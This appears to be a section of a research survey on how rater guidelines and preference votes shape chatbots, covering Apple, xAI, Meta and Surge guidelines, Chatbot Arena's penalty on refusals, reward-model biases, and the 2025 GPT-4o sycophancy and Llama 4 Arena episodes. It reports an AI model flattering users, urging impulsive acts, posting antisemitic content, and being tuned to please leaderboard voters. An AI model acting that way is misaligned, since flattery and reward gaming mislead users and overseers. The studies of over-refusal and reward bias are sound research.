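About 200 people in Barcelona who work for Transperfect, a translation and data company, rate answers for Apple's AI models. In 2025 Politico compared the guidelines they had used from 2024 to early 2025 with a version Apple issued in March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. The table combines the accounts of Politico's findings in 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump's nonsense* (2025) and AppleInsider.

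| Subject | Earlier guidelines | Guidelines from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful, with a definition that included "reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | No definition, but discrimination still harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies | Not on the sensitive list | On the list, and marked "controversial" |
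| Vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan | Not on the list by name | On the list |
| A user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical" | Possible discrimination based on political affiliation | "Radical" may seem "inflammatory or judgmental", and the question may stereotype a group |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

Gun control, LGBTQ+ rights and disputed territories in general were already on the sensitive list. AppleInsider explains that raters must pay closer attention to answers on controversial topics, and that these answers need more consideration, context and evidence. This would probably affect answer style more than refusals. For instance, answers about vaccines might become longer and more heavily qualified. But raters could interpret the instruction differently. One might reward an answer for citing more medical evidence, while another might think "controversial" means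 both sides should get equal space.

For the question about Trump supporters, the change may make little difference. Both versions treat the question's wording as a problem, so raters would probably prefer an answer that challenges the premise under either. According to 9to5Mac, Apple gave raters more detail on how to handle Trump-related subjects but didn't change how the model should behave.

Apple said that claims it had "shifted this approach or policy are completely false" and that it regularly updates the topics it uses for evaluation. Transperfect said it had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which changed any policy. 9to5Mac points out that Apple didn't deny the specific changes. AppleInsider considers them routine modernization and sees no evidence that Apple made them to please Trump.

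The dispute is partly about what counts as a policy. Apple may have kept its general principles but changed which subjects raters examine most closely, and raters work from the detailed guidelines. Apple's motive is harder to establish. The timing suggests a political one, but elections and vaccines would be sensitive subjects for a chatbot under any president. The guidelines had more than 70 updates in a year, so comparing two versions can't show when each change was made or whether Apple later reversed it.

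### xAI's tutors and Grok's answers

xAI calls its raters "AI tutors". A 2025 Business Insider investigation found that the company had told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", as CBS News relates. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had instructions to challenge the chatbot's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. These accounts describe one set of instructions, so they establish a standard but not a change.

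According to xAI's onboarding documents, Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. These rules can conflict. If a user asks Grok to agree that the moon landings were faked, correcting the user denies their bias, but a neutral answer treats a false claim as debatable. Most tutors would presumably favor the correction. On the effects of a minimum wage, they would first have to decide whether the debate has two reasonable sides, and their own politics could easily affect that decision.

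The New York Times compared Grok's answers before and after xAI's adjustments. Answers about the economy and government tended to move to the right, while those on social questions often stayed on the left, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. The tutors' instructions might be expected to move social answers most, since "woke ideology" is largely about social questions, but xAI may have trained little on the tutors' ratings, or the earlier training data may have outweighed them. The same article mentions research that attributes the left-leaning answers of most major chatbots partly to their training data and partly to training that rewards "kind and fair" responses.

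Some changes also happened too quickly for new ratings to be a likely cause. By the morning after one intervention, Grok was calling low fertility rates the greatest risk, a frequent theme of Musk's. Collecting new ratings and training on them would normally take much longer, while a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

Grok's system prompt had drastic effects in July 2025. xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. xAI investigated by running ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company blamed several lines in the instructions, including ones telling Grok not to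 fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

xAI could run this test within days because the trained model stayed the same while the instructions changed. To test a rater guideline properly, a company would have to get the same answers rated under the old and new versions, then train two otherwise identical chatbots on the results. None of the reports on Google, Apple or xAI describes such an experiment.

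### Leaked standards at Surge AI and Meta

Some guidelines come from the companies that supply the raters. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained safety guidelines from Surge AI, which hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to help train models such as Claude. Surge had last updated them in July 2024. Futurism gives some of the examples:

| Request | What the chatbot should do |
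|---|---|
| An essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda | Refuse |
| A good joke about gay people | Tell one that doesn't insult them or put them at risk |
| "How do I break into an office building?" | Refuse |
| A general account of avoiding security and finding unsecured entrances | Answer |

By this standard, the shopkeeper would probably get an overview of shoplifting methods. OpenAI's later policy similarly allows a broad description of how car thieves work. But the examples leave some comparisons unclear. Suppose a user asks how to break into an office building, and raters must choose between a refusal and a general account of unsecured entrances. One rater could choose the refusal because the question matches the forbidden example, while another could choose the general account because the guidelines permit that level of detail.

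Surge also told raters that chatbots shouldn't encourage anything "illegal", although they may describe crime analytically. Futurism notes that laws differ between countries. A rater in a country that bans cannabis might therefore object to tips on growing it that a Canadian rater would accept.

Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The July 2024 update makes the claim about its age misleading at best, though Surge may have written the first version much earlier. If Surge used the document only for internal research, the guidelines may never have affected a commercial chatbot.

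The evidence about Meta is stronger, because the company confirmed that the leaked standards Reuters obtained in August 2025 were genuine. Willison reports in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* that the standards ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviors Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable in training. They allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children, as well as racist pseudoscience and false medical claims, provided that the chatbot avoided certain language or added a disclaimer. Marketing AI Institute reports that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the standards, and that Meta said it was revising them. Many raters would presumably have rejected such answers on their own judgment, so the guidelines could have made the ratings more permissive than the raters themselves.

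### Raters who ignore their instructions

A guideline affects ratings only if raters follow it, and reports from September 2026 suggest that some don't. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI has contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain sensitive personal information. Hundreds of contractors rate and critique the answers, and part of their job is to check that ChatGPT doesn't flatter users too much or present itself as human.

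A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on a wider set of OpenAI projects that can involve more than 10,000 contractors. The contractors are not allowed to use AI for the work, but one said that people do so "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Other contractors check for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detectors, which OpenAI's document describes as unreliable, or to tell a suspected contractor what raised the suspicion. Mercor, a company that employs some of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

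If a rater secretly asks a chatbot which answer is better, the dataset records the chatbot's choice as a human preference. This could affect refusals, because the LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues tested usually favored compliance when people were split between a response that complied and one that refused. Undetected AI use might therefore make a pool of raters look more permissive than it is, although raters may use different models and prompts from those in the study.

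Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference because hundreds of others rate the same kind of material. A simple calculation supports this. If 60% of honest raters prefer the list of shoplifting methods to a refusal, and one rater in twenty deliberately votes against their own preference, the list's share falls only to 59%. As long as saboteurs are a minority and have the same preferences as everyone else, they narrow the majority without reversing it. One person can do more damage in a small pool, such as Anthropic's in 2022.

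### What companies disclose about their raters

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published surveys of their raters' ages, education and ethnic backgrounds. Chalkidis (2025), cited in *Position* by Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), found that reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training virtually stopped for major models after that year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from "users, human trainers, and researchers" among its main sources, but that phrase could describe almost any rater pool.

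The missing details would help show whether a pool is representative, and they could also help correct one that isn't. Xu and colleagues recommend recording raters' backgrounds so that developers can reweight their votes, as pollsters do when a survey reaches too few young people. In the earlier shopkeeper calculation, strict raters made up 30% of the pool, and 45% of all votes went to the refusal. Suppose the strict and lenient raters differed in a recorded trait, such as age, and half of the chatbot's users belonged to the stricter group. The developer could then count each strict rater's vote 1.67 times and each lenient rater's 0.71 times. The refusal's share would rise to 55%, the same as if the company had hired equal numbers of both. Without the background data, neither the company nor an outsider could make this correction.

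Xu and colleagues note that Nvidia originally released only the average scores in its public dataset HelpSteer2, but later added the individual ratings.

Under federal guidance from December 2025, companies that sell AI models to US government agencies must provide information on how they build, train or modify the models, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). An agency might use this requirement to ask who rated a model's answers and under what instructions. But the information goes to the agency rather than the public, and the guidance exempts open-source models and models used in national security systems.

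## Chatbot Arena users vote against refusals

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website for comparing chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site's operators use these votes to rank models, and researchers have also used them to train models. Unlike contractors, the voters have no guidelines on how to weigh safety, and they vote heavily against refusals. Models trained on their votes have done worse on safety tests and refused fewer harmful requests, though other kinds of training can weaken refusals too.

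Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. A shopkeeper who asks how people shoplift will probably vote for the answer that lists methods, but so will a thief who asks the same question, and the people the thief steals from don't vote. Arena counts the answer a voter picks as the winner. Anthropic's red-teamers also wrote their own prompts, but Anthropic counted the answer they picked as the worse one.

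### How often refusals win

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 single-prompt Arena comparisons. It separates ethical refusals, which decline for reasons such as safety or legality, from technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price. A response with a disclaimer raises one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

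| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The 8% win rate for ethical refusals is low partly because 41% of the votes were ties, many of them probably between two models that both refused. Without the ties, ethical refusals still won only about 14% of votes, compared with 52% for normal answers. Arena users' preference for long answers doesn't explain the result, even though refusals are short. After controlling for length, how closely the answer matched the prompt, and which models were competing, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by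 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

Users penalize warnings much less than refusals. A model that adds a remark about the law to the shopkeeper's list is at a disadvantage against one that gives only the list, but the disadvantage is much smaller than if it had refused.

Pasch suggests that users accept technical limits as a fact about the system, while an ethical refusal can feel like a judgment of the user. Some users may also favor a model that says it can't look up the gold price because they notice that the other model invented a figure. The votes don't include reasons, so they can't show whether either explanation is right.

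The labels are accurate enough to detect a gap of this size. Pasch classified 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small language model on them to classify the rest. The model was 88% accurate on test answers. GPT-4 Turbo, as a second annotator, agreed with the hand labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.668, just above the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Classification errors would mostly make the differences between types of answer look smaller.

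### Which refusals lose less

If Arena users objected only to needless refusals, they should accept refusals of dangerous requests. To test this, Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the 2,655 prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal, and it flagged only 30% of them. Many of the rest were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for lighthearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game.

On flagged prompts, refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43%, while on the rest they won 7% and lost 55%. Users are therefore somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request is clearly sensitive. But even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four out of five votes that weren't ties, so annoyance at over-refusal can't fully explain the votes against them.

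The rate also varied by subject. Refusals won 17% of votes on prompts flagged for hate, though there were only 41 of these. They won 15% on prompts flagged for illegal activity and 5% on sexual or violent prompts. The results for sexual and violent prompts are identical, as are those for the two categories of illegal activity, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

Ethical refusals also had a win rate 9 points higher when they were one standard deviation longer, and 1.6 points higher when they matched the prompt one standard deviation more closely. Longer refusals often include an explanation or suggest an alternative, which may be why users prefer them. For technical refusals, a closer match to the prompt was associated with a win rate 2.5 points higher, but length made no clear difference. Users did not compare short and long versions of the same refusal, so the longer ones may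 have had other advantages.

Users can also react to refusals by switching to another model. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena data to estimate how people choose between models, and whether they ask risky questions at all, when a model might refuse. It finds that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but also refused more often. This leaves room for weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. If every developer had to apply the same moderation policy, proprietary models could gain a larger share.

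A company that often refuses risky prompts may lose the users who write them. It would then learn little from its remaining users' votes about how the lost users wanted the chatbot to respond. Arena partly avoids this problem by letting users compare models from many developers, but its voters choose to visit the site and may not be typical of people who use chatbots at work or at school.

### Why LLM judges seem kinder to refusals

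In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons to find out whether LLM judges share the users' dislike of refusals.

| Type of answer and result | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal: won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal: lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Technical refusal: won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
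| Technical refusal: lost | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Normal answer: won | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Normal answer: lost | 33% | 44% | 47% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were, partly because GPT-4o declared ties much less often. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won 14% of decisions by users, 38% by GPT-4o and 32% by Llama. Technical refusals won 26%, 31% and 27% respectively, so the model judges differed from users mostly on ethical refusals.

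A regression that controls for answer length and for the type of answer each refusal was compared with gives similar results. Users penalized ethical refusals by 32 points and technical ones by 20. Both judges penalized technical refusals more, with GPT-4o at 12 points for ethical refusals and 20 for technical ones, and Llama at 23 and 29. Pasch attributes this difference to the judges' own safety training, which is plausible but untested, and takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right.

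This result and Zhang and colleagues' finding that an LLM judge favored compliance over refusal by 68% to 18% when human raters were divided can both be true of the same judge. Pasch compares judges with users who almost always vote against ethical refusals, while Zhang and colleagues compared a judge with raters who disagreed about refusals. A judge that picks the refusal 18% of the time is harsh on refusals compared with an evenly divided panel, but it would seem lenient on Arena, where ethical refusals won only 4% of votes against normal answers. Pasch's judges also still preferred normal answers overall.

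The effect of replacing people with an LLM judge therefore depends on which people it replaces. A developer who switches from Arena votes to an LLM judge would probably get a chatbot that refuses more, while a developer who switches from a more cautious group of raters might get one that refuses less.

### A method for finding out what raters reward

Pasch decided in advance to look for refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead searched seven preference datasets for patterns without specifying them beforehand, then checked which ones predicted the raters' choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, their paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes a method with three steps.

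First, the researchers describe how the two answers in each pair differ. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning, and they subtract one list from the other. The result contains useful information, but people can't read it directly, so they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each difference from a few reusable components called features. They allow 32 features per dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. If the shopkeeper gets a list from one model and a refusal from the other, one active feature might separate refusing from answering and another bullet points from prose. The sign of a feature's value shows which answer has more of that feature.

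Second, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature, such as "refuses user's request". A smaller version of GPT-5 then uses only that description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's actual values.

Third, they test whether the feature predicts which answer people chose, using

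P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·z + c·d)))

where z is the strength of the feature, d is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the votes. Including d keeps a general taste for long answers from passing as a dislike of refusals. The researchers convert b into a change in win rate, which compares the answer that has more of the feature with the one that has less.

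In Arena, refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points, so when two answers are equally long, the one that refuses gets roughly 35% of votes and its rival 65%. The penalty is smaller than in Pasch's data, probably because the feature is active in 16% of pairs and so must include many answers that are only somewhat reluctant.

The features capture much of what can be predicted about the votes, but how much depends on the dataset. They predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. They achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing in Arena, but only 30% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Arena votes seem to follow a few simple rules, while most of what a reward model learns from Anthropic's raters is harder to put into words.

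### What the seven datasets reward

The table gives some of the features that Movva and colleagues found, with the change in win rate for each.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
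| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfills requests that break content guidelines | +10 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF differ most sharply. A reward model trained on Arena would learn to penalize refusals, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF would learn to penalize compliance with harmful requests. Developers often mix several datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or have unexpected effects. These problems should be smaller when the prompt makes clear which standard applies, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' failed first experiment showed, but both Arena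 and PKU-SafeRLHF contain harmful requests, so the prompt may not make this clear.

In HH-RLHF, raters disliked deflection as much as they disliked compliance with violent or illegal requests. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that its raters had rewarded evasive answers. It doesn't refute the claim, because the dataset combines harmlessness comparisons with a larger number of helpfulness comparisons, in which raters had good reason to reject evasive answers. Testing the claim would require estimating the effect of deflection in the harmlessness comparisons alone.

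Raters in PRISM, a collection of conversations about contentious subjects, similarly marked down answers that declined to give an opinion and, less strongly, answers that asserted one as settled. They preferred neutral discussion of religion and substantive information about abortion. In the largest effect, informative answers of several sentences scored 44 points higher than refusals or brief acknowledgments. These raters seem to have understood neutrality as discussing a question evenhandedly rather than avoiding it.

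Some datasets can reveal little about whether people prefer refusals. Reddit's answers are comments by people, who can skip a question instead of refusing it. Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions as PRISM, which were to hold conversations about values. But its features concern content, such as budget or luxury recommendations, while PRISM's often concern whether the model engages at all. Movva and colleagues think the difference comes from how the candidate answers were generated. PRISM used 21 models with different refusal behavior. Community Alignment used one model and told it to write four answers with diverse values, so its raters seldom had to choose between an answer and a refusal.

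The raters, prompts, instructions and candidate answers all differ among the seven datasets, so we can't tell from the contrasts how much of the difference is due to the raters. Comparing percentages across datasets is also risky because each dataset has its own features. For example, "refuses user's request" in Arena isn't exactly the opposite of "engages violent/illegal requests" in HH-RLHF.

### When a correlation misleads

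Raters in Community Alignment probably penalized sustainability because the answers that brought it up missed the point. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one model recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the environment. Another, asked how to build a website, began with renewable energy for web hosting. The penalty is easy to misread as a dislike of environmental advice, but 75% of the raters described themselves as politically left or center. A reward model trained on their votes could still learn to penalize sustainability in general, including in answers to people who ask about it.

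Movva and colleagues therefore read some of the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They report that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests and that the winning answers were often unsafe. Some examples support this, including a request for sexual content involving an animal. Others are debatable. When one user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten her fellow passengers, the losing model declined because of "implied harmful acts", though many novelists would consider this a legitimate subject for fiction.

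Arena users' dislike of answers that avoid sexual roleplay is separate from their dislike of refusals. It was just as strong after the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. However, another feature, producing erotic content instead of refusing, raised the win rate by only one point. Arena users evidently don't reward all sexual content, and answers that fit the same short description can differ in important ways.

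Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations and can't prove that a feature caused anyone's vote. This limitation matters less for training, because reward models also learn from correlations.

### Reversing up to a thousand votes

To see how much the votes against refusals affect a reward model, Movva and colleagues reversed some of them. They ranked Arena pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and relabeled the refusal as the preferred answer in up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the best answer highest.

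The reward model trained on the original votes picked the right answer on 8.9% of safety questions. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned to score the wrong kind of answer higher. Reversing 1,000 labels raised its accuracy to 46.2%, while results on other subjects, including math and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The Arena releases in the study had about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small fraction of the labels had a large effect on this test.

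Recalculating Elo scores with the reversed labels also changed the ranking of models. Scores for 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A company that wants to rank high on the leaderboard therefore has a reason to make its models refuse less, even if it never trains on the votes.

Reversing the labels is a crude correction, however, because it treats every refusal at the top of the list as the right answer, presumably including debatable ones like the refusal to write the plane-crash interview. The researchers also tested only the reward model and didn't tune a chatbot with it, so their result doesn't show how many harmful or harmless requests such a chatbot would refuse.

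### Refusals after training on Arena votes

The earliest good evidence from a trained policy is in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). Ivison, Wang and colleagues took a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 and used DPO to train a separate version on each of 14 preference datasets. Their safety score is the average of two tests, XSTest and ToxiGen, which checks for toxic text about particular groups. The table also gives their score for following instructions.

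| Training data | Safety | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Arena votes, 2023 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Arena votes, 2024 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| HelpSteer | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| UltraFeedback, labeled by a language model | 91.9 | 52.8 |

The safety score stayed between 89.5 and 93.1 with the 12 datasets that didn't come from Arena. Arena was also one of the smaller sources. Its 2023 set had about 20,000 comparisons, while HH-RLHF had nearly 160,000. Ivison and colleagues conclude that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. But because the safety score isn't a refusal rate, it could have fallen because the model refused less, wrote more toxic text, or both. The datasets differed in their prompts and candidate answers as well as their voters.

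On the 2023 Arena data, the safety score fell to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. One possible reason is that DPO trains directly on the unsafe answers that users chose, while PPO reinforces only answers that the model writes itself, which may seldom be unsafe. Ivison and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured refusals directly. They continued pretraining an early version of OLMo 2, an open model with one billion parameters, on different material. One branch got 500 million tokens of ordinary web text. Another got the same amount of text about safety, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After identical instruction training, the two branches refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful prompts, respectively. The researchers then used DPO to train both on about 20,000 Arena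 votes.

| Harmful prompts | Refusals lost, web-text branch (points) | Refusals lost, safety-text branch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts only | 15.5 | 11.7 |
| Average | 9.1 | 6.8 |

The same votes therefore had different effects on two models that had seemed equally likely to refuse. The gap of 2.3 points is small but consistent across the three sets of prompts, so a developer can't use just the votes and a model's initial refusal rate to predict how much its refusals will weaken.

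Lu and colleagues saw larger losses without any Arena votes, so users' dislike of refusals may not explain the whole loss. The two branches lost 32.2 and 24.0 points after DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. That training used three times as many comparisons and ran for 469 steps instead of about 160, so the loss per step was roughly similar. The branches lost 16.9 and 6.1 points even after reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which didn't involve anyone's opinion of refusals. A model can apparently lose some of its tendency to refuse whenever further training doesn't reward refusing.

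The two studies disagree about UltraFeedback, which left safety unchanged in Ivison and colleagues' model. The models' earlier training may explain this. Lu and colleagues began with a model trained on only 49 billion tokens. When they started from a version trained on about 4 trillion, the web-text branch still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts and 84.7% of unsafe XSTest prompts after DPO on UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues' Llama 2 model had also had much more pretraining than the 49-billion-token model, which may have made its refusals harder to remove. Because the Llama 2 model kept its safety score with every dataset except Arena's, it provides the stronger evidence that something specific to Arena data lowered its safety. Training one chatbot on the original votes and another on Movva and colleagues' altered ones would show how much of that effect comes from the votes against refusals.

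## Length, formatting, hedging and flattery

When raters pick the better of two answers, they are also choosing between two styles. If they slightly prefer long answers, lists or praise, training can make a chatbot produce these habitually. Two releases in April 2025 made the problem widely known, although neither proves that ratings caused it. Experiments on smaller models give better evidence of how such habits form, and one suggests that suppressing one habit can create another.

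### Two releases in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

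The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect which answer scores highest. Suppose a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but half a point lower on user feedback. The candid answer has the higher total if both signals have equal weight, but the lower total if user feedback has three times the weight of the main signal. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

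The company calls this an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data. Whatever effect that data had in training, user approval helped the flattering version reach the public. In a small trial, users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it on that evidence, although some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the company's release tests tracked sycophancy.

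Earlier that month, Meta had announced that Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena. The announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which developers couldn't download. In a response Willison also quotes, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the customized version. The Decoder (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version later placed 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena had no specific rule against customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one experimental.

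Tuning probably explains much of the difference in rank, since both versions were called Maverick and faced the same kind of voters. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality", but did not say whether it had used Arena votes or other ratings. Llama 4 Maverick may also have gained votes by answering requests that its rivals declined, and not only through its style, since it lost five places when Movva and colleagues reversed some of the votes against refusals.

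### Length

In August 2024, Arena's operators had already described a ranking that discounts style by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. If one of two otherwise equal models wins 60% of votes because its answers are longer, the formula can attribute its 0.4-point lead to length and rank the two models equally. The adjustment is imperfect, because a longer answer may also contain more useful information.

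Reward models have the same difficulty in telling length from quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. They then compared answers of similar length from before and after tuning, to see how much of the gain in reward remained. They also repeated the training with a reward that depended on length alone:

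reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of that length scores 1 and one half as long scores 0.5, whatever it says.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Human raters | Upvotes on a technical forum | Automatic rules |
| Average length before and after normal tuning, in tokens | 100, then 230 | 203, then 257 | 59, then 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
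| Wins against the untuned model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the untuned model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The language models that judged these contests may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the untuned WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on the length-only reward won 56% with just 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive.

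The preference data favored longer answers only slightly, but the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation and lowered the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little from the raters except that they tended to choose the longer answer.

Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward long answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, using a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct one. An older model favored padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid rewarding length, were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was padded.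 A chatbot tuned with such a reward model could become terse even if its raters liked detail.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found another side effect, this time in a trained policy. They tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. At the highest penalty, a ten-token phrase, about as long as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", lowered the reward by 0.8 points.

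The length penalty reduced average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less useful for predicting whether it was right. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such penalties discourage hedging because it takes up words. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and the length would have considered the penalty a success.

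### Lists, jargon and vague claims

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness separately. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one of these traits. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

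The reward models' scores mostly matched people's preferences on lists. The models scored the list higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. On jargon and vagueness, however, the models' scores went against the human majority in more than half of the pairs. The models gave higher scores to answers full of technical terms and to answers that made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

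The reward models' training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was labeled better 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Some of the labels came from language models, so these figures don't reflect human taste alone. The earlier formula for the tuned policy shows how preferences of this size could change a chatbot that initially uses each trait half the time.

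| Trait | Share of labels in favor | Use after tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 65.5% | 66% | 78% | 99.8% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 54% | 59% | 85% |

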